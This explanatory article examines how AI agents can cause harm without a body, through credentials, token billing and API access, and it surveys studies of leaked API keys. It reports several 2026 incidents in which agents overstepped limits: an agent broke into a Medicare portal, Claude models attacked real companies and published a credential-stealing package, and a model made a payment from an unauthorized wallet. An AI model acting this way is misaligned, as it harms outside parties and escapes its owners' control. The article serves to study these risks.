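# AI risk without robots: harm through computing power, storage, token budgets and API access

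## Agents, credentials and metered billing

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it specifies and returns the results to it. Companies use agents to write software, handle orders, sort files and manage computers rented from cloud providers. Most of this work goes through APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, often for a fee. A request to a paid service normally carries a credential, a secret that the service uses to verify who sent the request. With a few credentials, an agent can delete a firm's records, spend its money or enter another firm's computers, all without a robot body. A thief who copies the credentials can do the same without the agent.

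### One task, step by step

In a hypothetical example, the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find last week's unpaid orders and save a list of them in the shop's cloud storage. The example follows the steps that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The host program, which runs the loop on the owner's side, first assembles the context, which is all the text it will send to the model in one call. The context includes standing instructions, a description of every tool available to the model and, at the end, the owner's request. The program sends the context over the internet to the company that runs the model, with an API key that identifies the account to charge.

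The model returns a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that names a function and fills in the details. Here the function is a search of the shop's orders, and the details are the dates and the word "unpaid". Nothing has happened to the shop yet. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It emits a request, and other software acts on it.

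In this case the host program does the acting. It looks up a second credential, which the owner stored when connecting the order system, and sends that system an authenticated request. The order system checks the credential, finds it valid and returns the matching orders. The program adds them to the context and calls the model again, sending everything it sent before plus the orders, since Codex and programs like it keep the history on their own side and supply it afresh each time. The provider bills that second call as well, old text included. (The orders now sit in the same context as the owner's instructions, and text that an outsider has planted in such a result can pass for an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.)

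The model's next output is another tool call, to write a file, and the program uses a third credential to save the list to storage. The third time the program calls the model, the output contains no tool call, only a message to the owner that the list is ready, so the loop ends.

Real jobs differ mainly in length. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, an agent fixes three failing software tests in four turns. It runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, then reports success. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says hundreds are possible. Anthropic's kit for building agents doesn't limit the number of turns or the spending unless the developer sets a limit.

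Agents get many of their tools from MCP servers, which use a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Codex runs its own commands in a sandbox on the owner's machine that restricts their access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which, as Bolin points out, have to enforce their own limits. So once the shop's request reaches the order system, what the agent can do there depends on the credential and the order system's own checks.

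### Credentials and scope

The credential for the model calls is most likely an API key, a long-lived string that lets anyone who holds it use the service at the key owner's expense. A developer creates one on the provider's website and puts it in the program's settings. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists preset key lifetimes from three hours to 30 days, along with a "Never" option for keys that don't expire. An older type of Anthropic key, which still works, belongs to a workspace instead of a person and can keep working after its creator has left the company.

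For the order system, the owner more likely clicked through a consent screen. This creates a delegated grant, in which the service issues the app its own credential and the owner doesn't share the password. The usual standard is OAuth 2.0, which Hardt (2012) illustrates in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* with a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, and that server gives the printing service a credential limited to stated purposes and a stated time. Without such a scheme, she would have to give the printing service her password. It could then do anything on the site that she could, and she could revoke its access only by changing the password, which would also lock out every other app she had given it to.

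The storage credential may come from a cloud role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a short time. The cloud provider issues the credential on request, and on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, it expires after a few minutes to several hours. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that a rented machine can receive role credentials when it starts up, and that every application on the machine can then use them. An agent installed there can therefore use them too, even if nobody intended it to.

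Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. Anthropic's give the same access to its models as the API keys they replace, so a thief can do just as much with one until it expires. The company also warns that the benefit may be lost if a permanent secret is used to obtain the short-lived credentials, because a thief who steals that secret can keep obtaining new ones.

A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. The shop's agent needs to read orders and write one file. If its credential for the order system covers only reading, a request to delete an order fails. Jones and Hardt (2012) reserve an error code for this, "insufficient_scope", in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion to Hardt's document of the same main title. But each service decides which scopes exist, and if it offers only full access, the owner can't choose anything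 narrower. Scope also doesn't account for purpose. Permission to write a new file may well include permission to overwrite an old one, and the service will carry out the overwrite even if it is a mistake.

The service cannot tell from any of this who sent the request. API keys and most OAuth credentials are "bearer" credentials. Jones and Hardt define a bearer credential as one that any holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". The service checks that the credential is valid and covers the request, then carries out the request. A credential proves only that the sender has the secret, which the owner, the agent and a thief can all have at once. Thieves can copy role credentials too, though these soon expire.

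Anthropic lets customers restrict a key to listed internet addresses, and some schemes require the sender to prove possession of another cryptographic key. These checks hamper a remote thief but do much less to constrain the owner's own agent, which typically runs on the owner's machine, from the owner's address, with access to whatever keys are there.

People add to the difficulty by lending agents their personal passwords and signed-in sessions. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, observes this across industries and warns that audit logs then record the agent's actions as the person's, so an investigator cannot tell which of them was responsible. Giving the agent its own account would at least separate it from its owner in the log, but a thief using the agent's credential would still look like the agent.

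### What the bill counts

Model providers charge by the token, a small piece of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF is about 125,000.

Security writers also use "token" to mean a credential. Jones and Hardt's standard, for example, is about "bearer tokens". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, calls the theft of API keys "token jacking" in an article that also explains billing by the token. A headline about stolen tokens may therefore refer to a copied key or to the model use that somebody ran up with it. It is safer to use "token" only for the billed text and "credential" for the secret.

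Input tokens are the context going in, and output tokens are what the model produces, which at Anthropic cost five times as much. Cached tokens are input at a discount. For a few minutes, or for an hour at a higher price, the provider keeps a processed copy of the beginning of a context, and it charges far less for that part when a later call opens with exactly the same text. Suppose that the shop's second call goes to Claude Opus 5.5 with 12,000 tokens of context, of which 10,000 repeat the first call and are in the cache, and that the model produces 500 tokens. At Anthropic's prices of November 2026 the call costs two cents:

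| Part of the call | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 10,000 | $0.20 | $0.002 |
| New input | 2,000 | $4.00 | $0.008 |
| Output | 500 | $20.00 | $0.010 |
| Total | 12,500 | | $0.020 |

Without the cache, the same call would cost 5.8 cents. At the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the company's most capable generally available model, it would cost 11.6 cents, and at those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for the model of that name, 14.5 cents. The discount is easy to lose. Bolin recalls a bug that made Codex list its tools in a varying order, which was enough to prevent a cache match.

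An agent's owner pays mostly for text that no person typed. Declaring Anthropic's browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request before the agent has opened a page. Anthropic charges no fee for fetching a document from the web, but the document enters the context, so a 125,000-token paper costs 50 cents to read on Opus 5.5 and, if it stays cached, another 2.5 cents on every later call that includes it. Engineers at Microsoft, describing a cost-control system called TokenOps, acknowledge that one call is cheap but note that a single run can need hundreds, and that the context often grows along the way.

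Besides tokens, Anthropic charges $10 for a thousand web searches. When it hosts the agent, it adds eight cents for each hour the session is running. A container (an isolated space for running code) costs five cents an hour once a customer has used up a monthly free allowance. In the company's example, an hour of coding on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs 58 cents, including eight cents for running time. Storage services generally charge for each gigabyte kept for a month, so data continues to cost money even when nobody uses it.

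Much of this is billed after use. Customers who use Anthropic's platform through Amazon's marketplace can pay only in arrears, with usage reported hourly and invoiced monthly. Direct customers can buy credits in advance. According to Unit 42, many providers set no limit on the tokens an account may consume, to avoid interrupting customers whose needs are hard to predict, and total the charges at the end of a billing cycle. An owner may therefore not learn of unwanted use until the invoice arrives, unless they have set a spending alert, which sends a notice, or a hard cap, which makes the service refuse further paid requests. Unit 42 has worked on thefts in which the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone discovered and contained them.

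### The four resources

An agent's credentials give it access to four resources. Computing power means the machines the agent's owner rents, and storage means the data the owner keeps on a provider's disks. The token budget is the model use the owner has paid for or is willing to pay for. API access is the ongoing ability to have services carry out requests.

| Resource | Misusing it | Exhausting it | Losing it |
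|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Running jobs the owner does not want, such as mining cryptocurrency for a thief | Unwanted jobs occupy every machine the account may run, and the owner's jobs wait | Someone shuts the machines down, or the provider suspends the account |
| Storage | Reading, copying or altering data against the owner's wishes | Junk fills the available space, or keeping it costs more than the owner can pay | Someone deletes the data, or the owner can no longer reach it |
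| Token budget | Spending it on a stranger's work, or on work of no value | The money runs out and the agent stops in the middle of a task | The owner pays for a thief's use and cannot get the money back |
| API access | Sending valid requests the owner never intended, including requests to other people's systems | Requests hit the service's rate limit, and it turns away the owner's as well | The service cancels the credential, and every program that relied on it stops |

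Computing power, storage, token budgets and API access overlap. API access matters most because an agent can usually use it to reach the owner's other resources. With a broad cloud credential, an agent can start a hundred machines or delete the backups. A credential that permits only model calls usually puts little at risk beyond the token budget.

Setting a token budget involves a trade-off even when only authorized users hold the credentials. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Persistent Billable State*, a study of attacks that inflate agents' bills, that an attacker can interrupt a task by using up the session's budget, but that without a budget the cost keeps growing. Ordinary waste can cause the same problems. If a shop owner allows a dollar for the list of unpaid orders, the agent may run out of budget halfway through. With no limit, it may finish the list but run up an unexpectedly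 high bill.

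## Why an agent can do harm without a body

Suppose the shop's agent, while listing the unpaid orders, mistakenly marks fifty of them as paid. Warehouse staff have no reason to doubt the database entries, so they pack the goods, and a courier delivers them. The shop has given away its stock, although the agent only changed entries in a database.

The general argument has three premises:

1. Firms and governments operate much of what people depend on, such as payments, records, software updates and rented machines, by sending authenticated requests to services.
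2. An agent can send such requests.
3. A service that accepts a request carries it out, or passes it to people and machines that do, and needs nothing more from the sender.

If all three hold, sending the request is itself the harmful act. A chatbot's bad medical advice does no harm until a person believes and follows it. But an agent's request to a payment service may go through without anyone reading it, or may reach a person whose job is to act on the record.

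Requests are normally authenticated, but the argument does not require this. A public web form takes requests from anyone, and an intruder can exploit a flaw in a server to make it accept requests it should refuse. Agents used both routes in 2026. The third premise most needs testing because it depends on what stands between a request and its effect, which varied considerably across that year's incidents.

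### Agents in outside systems in 2026

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on June 19 the agent failed to get non-public data from another health body and turned to Medicare's statistics portal. There it made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

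Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review of past runs, and emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours.

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" in AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and it is now public. He was more troubled by the intrusion itself, the first known time an AI agent had gained unauthorized access to the Australian government's systems. The government closed the portal, which was popular with researchers, and was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing.

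Claude models did more damage. Their break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to enter a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, the machines were online. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases, and the company found a fourth in August.

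The most serious impact Anthropic identified in July came from Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target in its exercise shared a name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later reassessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

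Claude Mythos 5 reached its victims indirectly, through a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. A document in its exercise told new employees to install a package that did not exist there, so the model set out to publish one under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money for the number and failed. (Rep. Casar's office, in the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered how close the model came to getting the money.) It then found a free email provider and published the package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was online. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package collected credentials there, and the model used them to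 enter one of the company's databases.

In another exercise, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. SecurityWeek reported that the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

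Anthropic found the first three cases by searching the records of 141,006 past runs, which it did because OpenAI had just disclosed an intrusion of its own. The first two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, saying that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and made the signs of a real internet clearer, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The change in explanation matters a great deal for judging the model but much less for the argument here, because the 15 systems ran the package regardless of whether the model thought they were real or simulated.

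The mildest case involves Claude Haiku 4.5. On July 18, Anthropic had the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

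Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed other kinds of action on real sites, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and accessing data that required a fee. The company called the real-world impact "minimal" and considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on June 26 a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. Its recorded reasoning addressed whether it had permission, but dismissed the question because the wallet's details were public and the "funds could be stolen anytime". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

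### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

Those cases are known because two companies searched their own records and published what they found. For a wider view, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and legal records, for events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records, each supported by a quotation from a source they had retrieved. They count harm as realized only if a real party suffered a real consequence. An attack on a live product that merely proves a point does not qualify. They also sort the records into four classes by how each event came to light:

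| Disclosure class | What it covers | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Attacks, or attempts, that someone observed in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | Failures that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | Flaws in released products that came out through reports to vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | Attacks that researchers staged | 86 | 3 |
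| Total | | 487 | 184 |

The figures 184 out of 487 (38%) and 87 out of 92 are shares of the events that somebody published and the registry's curators found. They don't measure how often agents fail or how often an agent's unprovoked mistakes hurt someone. A failure rate divides failures by the occasions on which failure was possible, and nobody has counted how often agents ran without incident between 2022 and 2026. An agent that deletes a company's database makes the news, while a near miss usually doesn't, and this alone could account for the 87 out of 92. The 38% depends just as heavily on the mix of classes in the registry. If researchers had published another 500 demonstrations without victims, the share would have dropped to 19% even though agents were no safer.

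Kumar and colleagues show that a few publishers strongly affect the measured rate of harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative system (one built on a language model or similar) itself took the action, 24% have realized harm, but this rises to 40% without the ten websites that supply the most records. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. Companies' policies also affect the number of reports. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a voluntary scheme in September 2026 and came with six reports. By mid-October there were 19, most of them about events in May or June. A chart of disclosures by month would show a sudden rise due more to the scheme than to the agents' behavior.

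The totals also include 44 records about physical machines that run on other kinds of AI, and 43 of those records involve realized harm. All 44 have to be excluded to assess harm without a body. Among the 441 records about generative systems, 140 involve realized harm, and in 81 of these the agent itself acted. Of the 92 safety failures, only 38 involve a generative system that acted itself, and 34 of those did harm. These cases are still ample evidence that agents can harm people through software alone, with no attacker involved, but they don't show how often this happens.

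The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's own July search found six such runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The gap mostly reflects which runs were counted. AISI's runs all used Mythos 5 with internet access, while Anthropic's search covered any evaluation run in which a Claude model might have got online.

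In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reported causes of incidents involving AI agents were the real ones. They first checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources available and corrected 76. Sources contradicted two more, including a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show; the broadcaster blamed the deletion on human error. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. They then rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a second version that lacked only the reported cause. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent.

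These percentages describe situations chosen because something had already gone wrong, so they overstate the danger of an average task. They are good evidence about causes, though some detail is lost. In the rebuilt Medicare case, the models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs and in none of the 30 control runs. The experiment shows that current models will cross this kind of boundary, but they used a sign-in saved in the browser, whereas OpenAI's agent had needed no account.

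### Objections

An agent's request can't pack a parcel or open a valve by itself. Physical effects still need people or machines, and whoever controls them has a chance to refuse. People are also needed to start the process. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that neither OpenAI's agents nor Anthropic's would have hacked anyone without prompting.

The Philadelphia tip bears this out. It could waste a detective's time only by reaching one, and it never did. Mythos 5 was likewise held up for a while by a demand for a phone number that it could not pay for. But no person stood between the malicious package and the security company's scanner, which installed the package because installing packages is its job. Nor does a person in the chain guarantee a refusal. In 36 of the registry's records a human acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of them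 ended in realized harm. (This is again a count of what people reported, so it shows only that the human step can fail.)

Someone asked the OpenAI agent to research medical spending, but nobody asked it to break into a server. The capture-the-flag prompts did call for an attack, though on a fictional target. A person's instruction started each of these runs but did not determine what the agent would do to outsiders. The objection is strongest for bodily harm. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. To cause an injury, an agent would have had to find equipment that accepts remote commands or people who trust what they read on a screen, though both are common.

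Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos offers a different reason for calm. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar treats the incidents as failures of containment and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. This supports the familiar reassurance that an agent's lack of a body is a weakness. An agent runs on somebody's machine, using somebody's account, and an administrator can stop the machine or close the account.

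Much of the record supports McKerchar's view. The Claude models in the July report gained access through basic means such as weak passwords, and Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the machines had been offline as intended. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically. Anthropic also reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in the three July cases, so ending the run would have ended the attack.

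But somebody has to notice first. The Medicare breach took place between about four and five in the morning, and the agency learned of it twelve weeks later. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, identified GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype as among the models involved. OpenAI could have switched the agent off, but according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the intrusion lasted days and OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

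Even PyPI's quick removal came too late for 15 systems. In the Medicare case there was no account to close, so the government had to close the portal. If someone is watching, cutting off access works well against harm that builds up or repeats, such as a runaway bill, but it does little about a single request that does its damage at once.

The remaining objection is that most digital losses, unlike a burned warehouse, can be reversed. A firm can restore a database from a backup, cancel a stolen credential and refund a mistaken charge. Official assessments of the 2026 cases partly support this objection. Anthropic described most of its cases on real websites as minor, and Marles said much the same about the Medicare data.

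Nobody can tell from the registry whether "most" is right. Kumar and colleagues left reversibility and financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources record them. The cases suggest that reversibility depends on the kind of loss. Deleted records can be restored if a separate copy survives, which often depends on luck or someone's foresight. A company can replace leaked credentials within hours of learning about the leak, but it can't recall copied data. The customers in the database that Opus 4.7 entered have to rely on whoever holds the copy. A thief would have had the same data, but in this case the holder was a laboratory that admitted what had happened.

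Undoing the harm also takes money and attention, first from the victim. The Medicare agent left one small test file on a server and took data that the government did not consider sensitive. In response, Australia closed a public service, moved its data, set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. Most of that work would have been necessary even if the agent had changed nothing, because officials would still have had to check.

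## How API keys leak

Claude Mythos 5's malicious package collected credentials from a machine that installed it. But many API keys leak without a break-in, because their owners publish them by mistake. If a developer puts a key in a program or its settings, anyone who receives a copy of either may also receive the key.

### Committed code

Most software projects keep their code in Git, a system that records each saved version as a commit, and many developers publish their code on the hosting site GitHub. Developers in a hurry often write a key directly into the code ("hardcode" it), and once they commit the file, the key is part of the project's history. Deleting the key from a later version doesn't remove it from the earlier one, which anyone with access to the project can still open.

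GitGuardian, a company that sells software for detecting leaked secrets such as passwords, API keys and other credentials, searches public GitHub for them. It counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%. They included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider.

Part of the increase comes from the amount of new code. Public commits grew by 43% in the same year, to about 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Secrets for AI services grew almost twice as fast as commits, presumably in part because many more people had such keys to leak.

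Detecting a secret also doesn't prove that anyone stole it, and GitGuardian has a commercial interest in large totals. Some of the secrets no longer work, and thieves may never have noticed some of the others. GitHub runs its own scans for leaked credentials, and cloud providers such as Google disable some leaked keys or alert the owners. But in 2016, attackers found an AWS key in Uber's code on GitHub and used it to reach data on 57 million people, as Demir, Vekaria and colleagues recount in *Keys on Doormats* (2026).

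Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at about twice the general rate, 3.2% against 1.5%. GitGuardian gives no such figure for other coding agents. Claude Code isn't necessarily at fault, because its users may be more likely to be building on an AI service, and so to have a key to leak. GitGuardian also points out that developers decide what to accept from the assistant and can override its warnings.

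Outsiders can count only the keys that leak in public. GitGuardian estimates that companies' internal repositories, which store a project's code and its history, are roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets. About 28% of incidents begin outside code, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira. People paste a key into a message there because a colleague needs it urgently. An intruder in the company's systems can find the key months later, and so can an AI agent connected to the company's chat.

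Owners often don't revoke leaked secrets. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

### Agent configuration files

An agent's host program often uses a configuration file that lists which MCP servers to contact and which credentials to present. GitGuardian found that popular setup guides recommend putting keys directly into this file. A user who later publishes the project folder also publishes the file. The online shop's file, for example, might hold one credential for the order system and another for storage, and a single upload would expose both.

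GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. Some of the rest may work too, because some kinds of secret can't be tested automatically. Skills, the folders of instructions and scripts that some agents load for particular kinds of task, can also expose keys when their makers share them publicly, but GitGuardian's count covers only the MCP-related files.

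### Compiled web pages

An owner can keep a key out of GitHub and still publish it in the finished website. To measure how often this happens, Demir and colleagues used the September 2025 records of HTTP Archive, a project that opens popular sites in a browser and stores everything the browser receives. They covered about 10 million sites, looking only at landing pages. They searched the records with TruffleHog, an open-source scanner that recognizes credentials by their format. For 14 services they then used each candidate in a harmless request to see whether the service would accept it. They found 1,748 working credentials:

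| Service | Use | Candidates | Working credentials | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Cloud computing | 1,515 | 283 | 4,693 |
| Stripe | Payments | 654 | 277 | 322 |
| Telegram | Messaging | 219 | 186 | 257 |
| OpenAI | Language models | 1,037 | 181 | 256 |
| GitHub | Code hosting | 1.9 million | 119 | 272 |
| SendGrid | Email | 255 | 100 | 2,898 |
| Eight others | Various | About 49,000 | 602 | 1,106 |
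| Total | | About 2 million | 1,748 | 9,804 |

The total for sites is the sum of the rows, so a site that exposed credentials for two services counts twice. Sites far outnumber credentials mainly because many sites load the same script from another company. One such script put a single credential on thousands of sites, whose owners had probably never seen it.

Nearly all the candidate keys came from the search pattern for GitHub, which also matches tracking numbers and file fingerprints that are common on the web. OpenAI's keys have a more distinctive format, but only 181 of the 1,037 OpenAI candidates worked, because somebody had already revoked or replaced the rest. A count of detected secrets can therefore be several times the number of keys a thief could use.

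Many of the exposed keys came from developers who thought they had kept them private. The usual advice is to store a key in an environment variable, a setting kept outside the code, and to use only the variable's name in the code. But before a site goes live, a build tool typically combines its scripts into a few files called bundles, which every visitor's browser downloads. The tool can replace the variable's name in those files with the key itself.

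Build tools are designed to prevent this by including only variables whose names start with an agreed prefix, often containing the word "PUBLIC". One owner told Demir and colleagues that an add-on had bypassed the rule and copied in every variable, even those the browser code never used. Another had mistakenly put the public prefix on a private Cloudflare key.

Scripts contained 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles. According to the paper's abstract, these keys appeared only in the bundles, so a scan of the source code would have missed them. Demir and colleagues infer this from where the keys were found and how build tools work; they did not search the sites' repositories. The owners' accounts fit this explanation, but only 40 owners gave a cause, and only eight of them blamed bundling. Others described test code that nobody had removed, or a customer who typed a secret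 Stripe key into a field meant for a public one. About 14 owners already knew that their keys were exposed, and one of them had scrambled a key to hide it from scanners.

Some owners replied that their keys were safe to publish. One had deliberately exposed an AWS key that could only add records to a single data stream, and accepted that strangers might send junk or drive up costs. Such a narrow scope limits the damage, but owners can be wrong about what a key permits. A developer whose radio transmitter firmware is used by many drone and toy makers said that an exposed GitHub credential could only read public code, then checked and found that it gave full access. A thief could have altered the firmware before it went out to manufacturers.

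Together, the 119 GitHub credentials let anyone who held them read and change the code in 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Demir and colleagues also found AWS credentials belonging to a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system. Those gave root access, the highest level, to several services, including the one where the bank stored other secrets.

Demir and colleagues searched older HTTP Archive records for the same credentials and found that they had been public for 12 months on average. The longest exposure was 60 months, which is as far back as the search went. The average covers only credentials that still worked in September 2025, so it doesn't describe a typical leak. A leaked key that its owner revoked within a week had little chance of being included. However, the measured exposures had not yet ended, so their full durations would be longer.

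The researchers then emailed the site owners. More than half of the 9,746 messages bounced, but the owners of 1,727 sites received one. Within two weeks, the number of reported credentials still visible on the web fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. Without a warning, about 10% of credentials disappeared in the first month after exposure, so the emails helped. OpenAI keys had the largest drop, from 153 to 44.

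Removing a key from a page doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it, and archived copies of the page may still contain it. Only revoking the key makes it useless, and far fewer owners revoked their keys than removed them. The researchers could confirm that 1,175 credentials worked when they sent the emails. Two weeks later, 865 still worked, a drop of 26%. (The starting figure is below 1,405 probably because some services blocked the checks.) After almost six months, 660 still worked. By then the number of credentials visible on the web had risen again, to 1,019, which Demir and colleagues attribute to accidental re-exposure. An owner who deletes a key from a bundle without correcting the build settings may well publish it again with the next version of the site.

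The count of 1,748 is a lower bound on the working credentials these sites exposed. TruffleHog found 557 types of credential, but the researchers tested those of only 14 services, which did not include Anthropic or Google. They scanned only landing pages, so they missed keys that appeared only on checkout or account pages. The scanner can also miss keys that a site encrypts or delivers in pieces. The count excludes keys that owners had revoked before the test, even if thieves had already used them. The number of dangerous exposures is less certain, because some of the 1,748 credentials, such as the key for the data stream, permitted very little.

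### Mobile apps and Google's public keys

Phone apps leak keys much as websites do, because the developer hands the finished software to strangers. Anyone can take an Android app apart with free tools and read any keys inside. Quokka, a mobile security firm, scanned 250,000 apps and found Google API keys in 39.5% of them, with more than 35,000 different keys, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*.

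For a long time this was not a mistake. Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secrets, and its instructions for Maps had them paste the key into the web page. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how these public keys became credentials for Gemini, Google's language model:

1. A developer creates a key to show a map on a website and puts it in the page. At this point it mainly identifies the project that Google should bill.
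2. The developer leaves the key on its default setting, "Unrestricted", under which it works for every API that is active in the project.
3. Perhaps years later, a colleague activates the Gemini API in the same project to try out an idea. Google uses the same key format for public identification and for private access, so the map key now works for Gemini too. Google sends no warning.
4. A stranger copies the key from the page. The stranger can now read files that the project's owner has uploaded to Gemini and use the model at the owner's expense.

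Google's console showed a general warning about unauthorized use when a developer created an unrestricted key. Developers who created their keys before the Gemini API existed could not have seen any mention of Gemini in that warning.

Leon, who works at Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Leon found 2,863 live keys that gave access to Gemini in this way. Their owners included financial institutions, security companies and Google itself, which had published one of its keys on a product website by February 2023.

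Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later Google replied that this was the intended behavior. Truffle Security objected, citing examples from Google's own websites, and on December 2 Google reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of keys. By December 12 Google had started blocking exposed keys from Gemini, but it was still working on the underlying cause in February 2026, when Truffle Security's 90-day wait before publication ended. Some owners found out from their bills, including one whose stolen Gemini key was used to run up $82,000 in charges in 48 hours, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026).

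Google fixed this in stages, starting on May 7, 2026, when it blocked unrestricted keys that had been idle for a long time. According to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*, all new keys from AI Studio, its website for Gemini developers, have been "auth keys" since May 28. An auth key belongs to a service account, an identity for a program, and by default works only for Gemini. On June 19, as Google announced on its developer forum, the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys, so an old map key no longer becomes a Gemini credential when a colleague activates the Gemini API.

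This doesn't help owners who have explicitly allowed a public key to use Gemini. Coding agents can cause this, according to *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide from Abbi Labs, which sells website scans. When asked to add an AI feature, an agent finds the site's public key in the settings, reuses it for Gemini and adds Gemini to the list of APIs the key may call.

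To deal with these keys, Google planned to reject every key of the old type, restricted or not, in September 2026. It is unclear whether it did. On September 7, Google's documentation still described the cut-off as a future change and restricted keys of the old type as working. The Abbi Labs guide, which summarizes the same documentation and is dated November 29, mentions the rejection of unrestricted keys but no wider cut-off. Google may have postponed the wider cut-off, or the guide may have left it out.

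Google also added a check for apps that call Gemini through Firebase, its toolkit for app developers. From November 2, Firebase was to reject requests without proof that they came from the genuine app, so a key copied from the app would no longer be enough to call Gemini. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reported that developers with older versions of their apps still in use could delay the change until January 21, 2027.

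### Packages that steal credentials

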